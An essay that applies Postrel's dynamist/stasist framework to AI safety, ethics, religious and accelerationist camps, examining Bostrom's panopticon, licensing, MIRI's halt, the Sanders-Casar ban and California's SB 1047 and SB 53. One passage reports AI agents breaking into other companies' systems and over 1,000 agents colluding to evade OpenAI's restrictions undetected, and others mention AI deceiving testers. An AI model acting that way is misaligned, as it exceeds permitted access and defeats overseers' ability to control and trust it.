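# Dynamists and stasists in the AI debate: where safety advocates, ethics critics, religious critics and accelerationists fall

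## Postrel's categories and how to apply them to AI

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel described two opposed views of the future, which she called dynamism and stasis. Dynamists think progress comes from decentralised, open-ended trial and error. Stasists value stability and control, so they want either to steer change towards a chosen result or to undo it. Postrel, an American journalist who had long edited the libertarian magazine *Reason*, was writing about 1990s disputes over free trade, immigration, biotechnology and the early internet. She thought her division explained them better than left and right did.

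The argument over artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023 has produced similarly odd alliances. Some people fear that advanced AI will kill everyone and want governments to restrain it. A second group cares more about the harm that AI does already, a third objects to it on religious grounds, and a fourth wants all of it built faster. Postrel warned in her introduction that "dynamist" and "stasist" are not new names for technophile and technophobe, so the fourth group are not automatically dynamists and the other three are not necessarily stasists.

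### What the words mean

Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean "not just change but evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". People try different things, see what happens, and keep or copy what works. In a later interview with The UnPopulist, she said the central value is learning for dynamists and stability or control for stasists.

Postrel divides stasists into two groups because some want stability and others want control. Those who want stability are reactionaries, a term used here as a description and not an insult. They want to keep or restore an earlier way of life, and their ideal is something like the self-sufficient family farm or the old city neighbourhood where everyone knew everyone. Pat Buchanan, the conservative commentator and presidential candidate, spoke fondly of the world where his father lived in one place and did one job all his life. The economist E. F. Schumacher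 complained in *Small Is Beautiful*, a founding text of the green movement, that modern transport had made people "footloose".

Technocrats accept change, and often like it, provided that experts or officials control it. Postrel's emblem for them is the "bridge to the twenty-first century" that Bill Clinton promised in his 1996 campaign, because a bridge runs from one known point to another, specialists design it, and nobody can move it afterwards. Her other example is the Nixon administration's 1974 plan to ration petrol, which would have allowed a driver 37 gallons a month in a city with fair public transport and 33 in a city with good public transport. Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies*, an economist's 2024 essay on the book, points out that stasis in this sense is compatible with economic growth so long as the growth follows a known and predictable course.

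Reactionaries and technocrats, the two kinds of stasist, used to be enemies, since the rebels of the 1960s opposed planners. By the 1990s, Postrel argues, reactionaries had learned that an agency built to manage change can also stop it. Her longest example is the FDA's 1992 moratorium on most silicone breast implants. David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, defended it on the technocratic ground that the law required proof of safety before sale and the manufacturers had not supplied it. But the moratorium allowed implants for women who had had a mastectomy and refused them to women who merely wanted larger breasts. Postrel argues that no study of risk could have produced this distinction, which rested on a judgment about which wishes are respectable.

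### Why the division cuts across left and right

The book's first chapter opens with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate programme *Crossfire*. The producers seated Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology and former anti-war protester, on the left, and Buchanan on the right beside the president of the World Future Society. Within minutes Buchanan told Rifkin he sounded like one of Buchanan's own columns. Both men thought the new economy destroyed jobs that ordinary people would never replace, and both wanted the government to act.

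Postrel found similar alliances across party lines on trade and immigration. In 1994 Buchanan and Rifkin signed a letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the anti-feminist Phyllis Schlafly. In 1998 members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, voted by 60 per cent to 40 against calling for lower immigration. The founder of Earth Day and a former Secretary of the Interior had supported the proposal on the ground that America had too many people. Technocracy also crossed party lines. Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker of the House, worried in 1984 that the personal computer revolution lacked a coherent plan, and praised the centrally run French Minitel network as a model.

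These coalitions agreed only on what to stop. Buchanan wanted the steel mills back, while Rifkin imagined cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people that made nearly everything they used. Postrel thinks stasists will always have this weakness, because each has one best future in mind and those futures are incompatible.

Even some readers who shared Postrel's liking for markets did not find her scheme useful. Mises Review called the choice between change and no change a dumb question, because some changes are good and others bad. But Postrel's distinction is about how a society should find out which changes are good, and a dynamist can loathe a particular result. A friendlier review, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Enemies of the Stasis*, makes an objection that is harder to answer, that dynamism and stasis are "instrumental, not primary": people favour open-ended change while they expect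 it to serve their deeper values, and turn against it when they don't. As evidence, the reviewer says that the American left was optimistic about change in 1945, when conservatives feared it, and that the two had since traded places. If so, a camp's view of AI may reflect whether it expects to gain from AI, and could reverse within a few years.

### Dispersed knowledge

Postrel bases her case for dynamism on a claim about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom the Niskanen Center's *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* lists among her influences. Hayek argued that nobody can gather in one place the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people who each know their own wants and circumstances. Postrel draws the political conclusion that the power to decide should be dispersed wherever knowledge is.

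Much of this is also tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A hairdresser knows how a cut will fall, and a factory manager knows which machine can't run any faster. A system that makes people justify their plans to a board will therefore favour good talkers. In *The Future and Its Enemies* Postrel illustrates this with a 1910 case in which American railways asked a federal commission to let them raise freight rates because their costs had risen. The lawyer Louis Brandeis opposed them with an expert who testified that "scientific management" could save them a million dollars a day, and Brandeis won. By the First World War the railways were in such trouble that the government took them over and promptly raised rates by about as much as they had been asking for. The case shows how an articulate outsider can beat people who know the business better, though one case can't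 prove that practitioners generally have better judgment than experts.

Postrel says that one question dividing the two sides is whether mistakes are permanent disasters or "correctable by-products of experimentation". Her argument for trial and error depends on somebody being left to learn from the error, as there is after a failed shop or a bad haircut. People who think that AI could end humanity believe that one of its errors could leave nobody to learn from it, and much of the dispute over whether they are stasists concerns this difference.

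### Dynamist rules

Postrel still thinks a dynamist should want some rules. *The Bonds of Life*, Reason's extract from the book, is about which ones, and in it she gives five characteristics of them.

1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge. New York's licensing law failed this test in 1966, when the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon had to show examiners that he could do finger waves and reverse pin curls, the styles he had spent his career replacing.
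2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. A shipping container carries chainsaws or dolls, and the internet's basic protocols carry packets of data without regard to what is in them. That is how the network came to have uses its designers had never thought of.
3. They allow commitments that people can understand, rely on and enforce. Two Peruvians who wanted to start a button factory, one with the machine and the other with the customers, could not count on the courts to uphold their bargain. Each would do better to settle for a less able relative.
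4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. Toyota learned in 1970 that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half Toyota's own time, and eventually got the job down to three minutes. Free trade then forced American carmakers to catch up.
5. They provide a framework inside which people can set up more specific rules that compete with one another. Bob Jones University, which is fundamentalist, and freewheeling Berkeley run on very different codes under the same law of contract, and a student who dislikes one can leave for another.

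Several of these need a working state to run the courts and the land registry. Postrel credits the British authorities with protecting innovation when they enforced the law against the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Her fullest example of good rule-making, the fishing rota of Alanya in Turkey, depended on a national law that allowed local cooperatives to make such arrangements. The fishermen then spent more than a decade working out whose boat should go where. Dynamists want, in her phrase, "a world in which rules govern the appropriate level of life". So a proposal to regulate AI doesn't by itself show whether the person making it is a dynamist or a stasist.

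### Four questions

This report uses the four questions below to test every camp in the same way. They are an interpretation of Postrel's book, which gives no checklist for telling dynamists from stasists.

1. Is the outcome fixed in advance?
2. Who decides?
3. Does anyone need permission before trying?
4. Is the ideal an expert design or an inherited way of life?

The first question comes from Postrel's contrast between a blueprint and an open-ended process, the second from the argument about dispersed knowledge, and the third from her summary of stasis as a society that changes "only with permission from some central authority". These three questions separate dynamists from stasists. The fourth separates technocrats from reactionaries, and it matters only when the earlier answers point towards stasis.

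Laws against working at home show how the questions work in a case without AI. Postrel mentions these laws among the rules that assume "neither technologies nor tastes will change". She says little more about them, but late twentieth-century America had many. FEE, a free-market foundation, described a near-total ban in Chicago that made it illegal to connect a home computer to an office one. Federal law restricted home work in particular trades. The Department of Labor's *Employment of Homeworkers in Certain Industries* (1984), a rule on home knitting, was based on a statute that lets the Secretary of Labor restrict such work. Employers in seven industries, including jewellery, gloves and women's clothing, still need a certificate before anyone starts work at home, according to the Department of Labor's *Industrial Homework*.

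Chicago fixed the outcome by barring people from using a house as an office, even if the neighbours never noticed the typing. The city made the decision, and the worker and the employer had no say. Permission was almost impossible to get. The federal rule is milder because people can get a certificate, but they must get it before they start. Both rules are therefore stasist on the first three questions.

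The fourth question has different answers for the federal limits and for city zoning. The federal limits are technocratic, with a serious purpose. They are labour standards motivated by a fear of sweatshops, since an inspector can't easily see how long someone sews at a kitchen table or for what wage. (Reason reported that unions were also alarmed when computer work began to move into the home in the 1980s.) City zoning is technocratic in method, since planners draw the map, but somewhat reactionary in aim, since it protects an inherited picture of the quiet residential street. The questions classify a law without showing that it is bad, and a person could accept every answer here and still want the federal limits.

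By comparison, under a proposal for Los Angeles published in the Los Angeles Times (1995), a home business would be legal if it caused no more traffic, noise or disruption than an ordinary household, and illegal if it brought in several employees or sold goods on the premises. *On Castles and Commerce* (2001), a law review article, recommends the same approach, called performance standards, which limits a business's effects on its neighbours but not the kind of business it can be. The Los Angeles plan still included a permit, with a fee of $20 to $25, and promised stricter enforcement. But it left the outcome open and let households decide within the limits. The plan is mostly dynamist, though the third question counts against it. Many AI proposals will also be mixed, and it is better to report that than to force a verdict.

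### The four camps

AI safety advocates worry mainly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which they call an existential risk. Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, describes them as early adopters of technology with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, knows them well and finds the charge that they oppose technology plainly wrong.

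AI ethics critics care most about the harm AI does now: biased decisions, surveillance, badly paid labour behind the scenes, and the power of a few large companies. Many regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from these harms, and some suspect it flatters the companies that sell AI.

Religious and traditionalist critics object that AI threatens human dignity, work, family life or people's relation to God. They include Catholic and evangelical leaders and conservative writers who don't appeal to doctrine. These critics seem to fit Postrel's category of reactionaries, although someone can want to protect something human without wanting to return to an earlier way of life.

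Accelerationists say that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The best known are the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", quoted in Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, describes technology joined to markets as an engine of "perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". Accelerationists call people who would slow AI "decels", short for decelerationists, and those who expect catastrophe "doomers".

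### What Postrel has said about AI

Postrel's own remarks on AI are mostly about work and creativity. Her September 2025 newsletter post, *AI Slop and Human Play*, compared the flood of bad machine-made text and video to the spam that nearly ruined email around 2000. Better filters dealt with spam, and she expected AI agents to deal with slop. She had little sympathy for people whose jobs consist of "routine brain work", which she thought nobody has a right to be paid for. She was pleased by how individuals were using the tools. For example, a New Yorker with minimal programming skills had used his knowledge of the city's rent controls to build a simulator of them.

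Postrel discussed AI and work with Brink Lindsey, a writer on political economy, in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (August 2026). She expected AI to change work slowly and in complicated ways, with some movement from white-collar jobs to jobs where physical presence matters. She expected winners and losers, and did not think the gains would all go one way. A musician at a conference had told her that people outside the elite were taking up AI tools while people at places like Princeton worried about them, and her nephew, a furniture maker, was using AI to run his business.

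Lindsey asked Postrel why Americans were so gloomy about AI. He suspected they feared a life without purpose, but Postrel thought they were simply afraid of losing their jobs and not being able to pay the mortgage. She compared them to the original Luddites, who in her account were not idealists and had themselves profited from the earlier spinning machines. She also blamed the state of journalism. Reporters have watched their trade shrink for at least 25 years, and she thinks this colours what they write about new technology. She saw a much more hopeful mood in China, where people remember recent rapid growth.

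That is a dynamist's view of the labour market, but it doesn't classify the AI camps, and neither does the 2025 post. She used the word "stasists" once in the conversation, about the generations of Americans who grew up after the country cut off most immigration in 1924, not about people who are afraid of AI. Neither speaker discussed extinction or the licensing of AI developers, so we can't infer her views on either from the exchange. She has come closer to the subject elsewhere. Postrel (2024), in *Dean Ball on AI regulation*, interviewed a policy researcher who specialises in AI regulation, and Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #45* (2025) carried an interview with her on technocrats, dynamists and Elon Musk. Toner, not Postrel, set out in 2025 to apply the book to AI safety.

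Readers looking for Postrel's own verdict on the camps will probably come across You on AI's *Virginia Postrel — On AI*, which has a chapter on dynamists, stasists and the politics of AI. A language model wrote it, and the title page describes it as a "simulation of thought", so it is not evidence of what she believes.

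## AI safety advocates: are they technocrats?

Critics usually accuse AI safety advocates of disliking technology or of being unable to tolerate risk. Toner rejects both charges. On risk, she says the advocates she knows like the bets venture capitalists like, with a small chance of an enormous payoff. She found a better account of what annoys the critics in Postrel's book, which Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, had recommended to her. She argues that some of the policies advocates favour are stasist, and that the community as a whole "can have a stasist vibe".

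Toner does not think AI safety is stasist by nature, but she sees stasist leanings in a philosophy paper about dangerous inventions, a proposal to license AI developers, a preference for having few AI projects, and efforts to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. She also points to safety advocates' habit of asking one another for their "theory of victory", meaning the end state they are working towards. She does not object to planning backwards from a goal, but she thinks it is a mistake to fix on one outcome in advance.

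Nobody on her list wants to go back to an earlier way of life, so if they are stasists, they are technocrats. The original texts support her view to different degrees.

### Bostrom's urn

The paper Toner likes least is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and has no way to put a ball back.

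Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students it sent home would have tried to guess why. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, states would have confiscated glass and batteries and searched people's homes after a few cities had been destroyed.

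The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

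Bostrom then considers possible remedies. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Restricting materials fails if they are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who don't care about being caught. The only general remedies left are policing that stops nearly every attempt beforehand and a global authority that can make states cooperate. The policing is needed if anyone can build the weapon, and the global authority if the weapon rewards whichever state strikes first. He mentions AI as one possible source of the second kind of weapon.

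To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer. If the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, covering everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only hours of warning, so he argues that it might have to exist before anyone needed it.

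Bostrom stops short of recommending surveillance and global government. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives a pro tanto reason for both measures, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he says the paper has "not settled" whether they would be desirable overall. He also lists the dangers, among them that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. His practical suggestions are modest, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories.

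Though Toner grants that the paper may be an exploration rather than a programme, she objects that it has been influential, and that much of the safety community shares its underlying attitude that only top-down control can handle a sufficiently dangerous technology. She knows the community well, but she doesn't try to measure how many people hold this attitude.

The four questions give mixed results for the panopticon. Its purpose is to make it safe to go on inventing, and the policing need only suppress acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, so the outcome stays fairly open. But it is about as stasist as a proposal can be on who decides. One authority sees everything, and Bostrom likens a country that opted out to protect its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Nobody would have to apply for permission, but an officer could intervene at any moment,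 which would have much the same effect. The proposal's ideal is a system designed by experts.

### Licences for frontier models

The licensing proposal is closer to ordinary politics. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It concerns frontier models, which it defines as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and a model can spread quickly once someone publishes or steals it.

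"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for compliance, along with voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine developers after a violation.

The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It reserves licences for the riskiest AI, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and says that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would apply before training, since thieves may steal a model before its release and companies may use it internally without ever releasing it. Licensing development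 is less common in other industries, but American law already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who handle certain dangerous germs. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that hasty rules could become hard to change, that industry could capture a regulator with too little expertise, and that regulation can strengthen established companies.

These qualifications tended to get lost as the idea spread. According to Toner, the part of the AI policy world that worries about existential risk treated licensing as its standard recommendation for months. In August 2023 she helped run two workshops on how it might work. Participants concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then, and the push for it soon faded.

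Licensing is clearly technocratic because it puts a public agency in charge and requires developers to get permission first, though it doesn't prescribe what people should use AI for. The FDA, which runs the drug approval process that licensing is compared to, is also the agency in Postrel's longest example of technocrats at work. Her argument from dispersed knowledge implies that licensing would run into trouble, because examiners would have to judge things that the model's developers understand better.

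An advocate can reasonably reply that Postrel's hairdressers and factory managers know things an official can't, whereas the developers of a frontier model often don't know what it will be able to do until they have trained it. Leaving the decision to developers therefore doesn't give it to people with the necessary knowledge. But the regulator lacks that knowledge too. Anderljung and colleagues concede that methods for testing models were at an early stage, and an agency without a good test would be granting licences on the basis of paperwork.

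### Fewer projects and fewer users

The next item on Toner's list is an assumption more than a policy. Many safety advocates long took it for granted that the world would be better off with few leading AI projects, perhaps only one. They thought a handful of leaders could more easily agree to slow down if they came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before anyone had solved the alignment problem of making such a system do what people intend. A government could also monitor a handful of projects more easily than dozens. Toner cites a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, which models a race between AI teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety. The paper concludes that reducing the enmity between the teams helps, as does reducing their number.

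Most of the theories of victory Toner has heard involve a single project, which may be international, American, or run by whichever laboratory the speaker trusts. Their proponents usually put off the question of what the project should do after winning. A single project is the most stasist idea among safety advocates, since it fixes the winner in advance and gives up the competition and criticism that Postrel's rules protect. Toner's recollections and one old paper are not enough to show how common the idea still is.

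In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues against the related idea that governments should keep dangerous AI away from most people indefinitely. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to lock down the trained parameters of their models, and developers to build in safeguards, so that terrorists can't get help with a bioweapon or an attack on the power grid. Toner agrees about the threat but objects that, although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

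She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

She proposes instead that society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading laboratory building a dangerous capability and everyone having it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and power grid operators can mend their defences with help from the newest models. Local governments and start-ups can do some of this without waiting for a treaty. She is also happy for developers to hold back a new capability for a while, since this lengthens the buffer.

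Toner's approach is a thoroughly dynamist way of dealing with a serious danger, but she acknowledges its limits. If AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short. The argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous people getting weapons but none with machines smarter than themselves. She also reports that many who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay, and that they fear an AI takeover at least as much as terrorism but think it sounds wacky. People often use "nonproliferation" to mean either an indefinite restriction, which is stasist, or a head start for defenders, which needn't be.

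### Halts and bans

Some advocates have asked for much more than a licence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, is the oldest organisation devoted to the danger from superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost everything. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The signatories would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could go on using the AI they already had.

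MIRI's case for a halt rests on how developers build AI models. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, so engineers can't find a dangerous goal and delete it as they would fix a bug in ordinary software. MIRI does not expect developers to solve this problem before they build superintelligence. The halt it proposes has no fixed end date and would last until developers could proceed safely.

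A year later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that proposed something similar. Neither man comes from the safety movement, but the bill addresses the movement's central fear. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and work on advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

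Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that developers would still need permission after the pause, submitting plans before development and getting final approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

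In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. All three companies had earlier promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and the bill's sponsors said it would hold them to that promise.

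People worried about AI disagreed over the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported endorsements from employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors and told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had asked the Senate in 2023 for an AI agency, also declined to support the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

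The definition is also a problem. Superintelligence usually means something well beyond human ability, but the sponsors' summary counts any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is serious because the sponsors cite the misbehaviour of existing systems as their reason for acting, and that misbehaviour is close to what the list of precursor traits describes.

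Both proposals are technocratic. Officials or inspectors decide, developers above a certain level need permission or can't proceed at all, and the ideal is a regime designed by experts. They are not reactionary, since MIRI would leave existing AI alone and Casar spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The Sanders–Casar bill has a democratic argument that MIRI's draft lacks. Sanders says that the public, not a few technology "oligarchs", should determine the future. But a vote in Congress would still be a single decision made by a majority, while Postrel favors decisions dispersed among many people.

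### Trial and error needs survivors

This verdict would not much trouble most safety advocates. Toner agrees with the answer she expects from them, that dynamism is obviously the ideal but is no help "if all the humans are dead or totally disempowered".

Safety advocates' reply relies on Postrel's own reasoning. When a shop fails, the loss is small relative to the economy, the neighbours can see what went wrong, and the people who took the gamble bear most of the loss. None of this might hold for a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The damage could be worldwide and come too quickly for anyone to learn from an early warning, and it would fall on billions of people who had never agreed to the experiment. The system might even deceive the people testing it, which would make the feedback false. Someone can therefore accept everything Postrel says about hairdressers and shipping containers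 and still think her method fails for superintelligence.

A second part of the reply is that a society that waits ten years to build superintelligence can still build it afterwards. The delay would do harm, including the deaths of people a new medicine would have saved, but a society that builds superintelligence and loses control of it has no further choices. On this view, people who want an open-ended future should support a temporary limit.

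Toner includes human agency in what dynamism means. She doesn't think Postrel would celebrate an economy in which AI systems invented and traded rapidly while people were dead or powerless, even though it would have plenty of variation and feedback. She uses Bostrom's phrase for such a world, "a Disneyland with no children". So she would rather ask how AI threatens a dynamic future, including through extinction, than how to make AI safe.

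This changes how we classify the people more than how we classify their proposals. Someone who wants a halt only because they fear extinction, and who would lift it once the danger had passed, does not value stability for its own sake. Similarly, a doctor who orders a quarantine may have nothing against travel. But a halt, like a quarantine, would put a central authority in charge and make people ask permission before trying things, whatever its supporters felt about the open future.

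Making a limit temporary can really change only the answer to the first question, whether someone has fixed the outcome in advance. A limit that ends when a stated condition is met leaves the outcome open, provided people could actually meet the condition and check that they had. MIRI's condition is that development has become safe, and its critics may suspect that MIRI will never admit it has. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new agency had its rules ready, but the sponsors' summary sets no deadline for that. Their ban on superintelligence is permanent, so the argument from temporary limits doesn't cover it. Postrel describes agencies that learn to stop the change they were meant to manage, which is a reason to want an expiry date in the law.

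The reply also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Toner says that if pure black balls exist, we are probably doomed anyway. She thinks advocates dwell on remedies for that case and neglect the harm those remedies would do if there are none. Many dangerous technologies are probably dark grey, and the damage they do depends on how well society has prepared.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that more and faster invention could make the world safer. If the urn holds a black ball and a white ball that is its antidote, someone drawing one at a time has an even chance of getting the black ball first, but two people drawing at once get the danger and the antidote together. Vaccines and better protective equipment could work like this against bioterrorism. Faster progress also shortens the wait for an antidote that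 comes late. A regulator who blocks dangerous inventions may also block antidotes, and North Korea would ignore a United States ban on enriching uranium by laser that General Electric would obey.

The argument assumes that every danger has a remedy and that people survive long enough to use it. For superintelligence, the remedy would be a reliable way to control it, which has to exist before superintelligence does. Speeding up everything equally would make both arrive sooner but in the same order, which doesn't help if superintelligence would arrive first and people couldn't recover from the first failure.

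The essay is more persuasive about governments. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge's killing of nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A worldwide surveillance state would be a mistake that nobody could easily correct. So the argument about survivors applies to the controllers too, and anyone who fears irreversible errors should also fear an authority that nobody can remove. Toner agrees, writing that if people avert the worst dangers "by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded".

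### Disclosure, audits and concentrated power

Toner credits safety advocates with beginning to see this. They increasingly list concentrated power among the existential risks from AI, a change she attributes partly to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, who was circulating a draft on the subject in mid-2024. The idea that AI could help a dictatorship last for ever was older, but advocates had only recently begun to treat it as a reason to doubt centralised remedies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher outside the community, had gone further and argued that centralised power is a worse danger than a misaligned superintelligence.

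This worry goes with policies very different from licensing, and Toner checks several of them against Postrel's five characteristics of dynamist rules. Requiring AI companies to disclose what they know about their models gives other people information they can act on as they choose, and makes criticism easier. Legal protection for whistleblowers does the same from inside the company. Independent audits help a company make promises that outsiders can rely on, and Toner thinks they could count as one of Postrel's nested frameworks. She also values openly released models, with some delay for the most advanced ones, and the kind of defensive technologies that d/acc supporters want to speed up.

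Disclosure is easier to defend as dynamist than audits are. Whether an audit is dynamist depends largely on what happens to a company that gets a bad report. If the company hires an auditor, publishes the findings and leaves customers to judge, the audit is dynamist. If the state writes the standard and nobody may release a model that fails it, the audit is in effect a licence.

Safety advocates also proposed these milder policies early on. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside scrutiny of models in the same paper that raised licensing. They also wanted developers to keep monitoring a model after release and repeat the risk assessment when they learned something new, which is what Postrel calls feedback. California legislators had to choose between the stricter and milder parts of this programme.

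### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored it. The bill concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

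| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive modified versions | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | A written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing specific to each model |
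| At release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report on the model |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | No compulsory audit; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
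| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Penalties | For violations that cause or imminently threaten serious harm, up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat violations | Up to $1 million for each violation |

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get anyone's approval, though people often discussed it as a licensing law. The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped both provisions in August 2024. The final version would have required developers to take "reasonable care" and left them to decide whether a model was fit to release. The Attorney General could have sued if a developer judged badly and caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it.

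The bill therefore left the outcome open, and it let the developer decide first and a court decide last. Postrel's dynamists rely on the common law, which has long held people responsible for careless harm. The bill looks less dynamist on the third question. Developers wouldn't have needed permission, but they would have had to prepare a safety protocol before training a model whose abilities they didn't yet know. A new state board would also have helped decide which models the law covered and how auditors should work. SB 1047 was partly technocratic, but much less stasist than the previous year's licensing scheme.

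Newsom said that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Neither objection was that the bill was too cautious. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in a June 2025 report they recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

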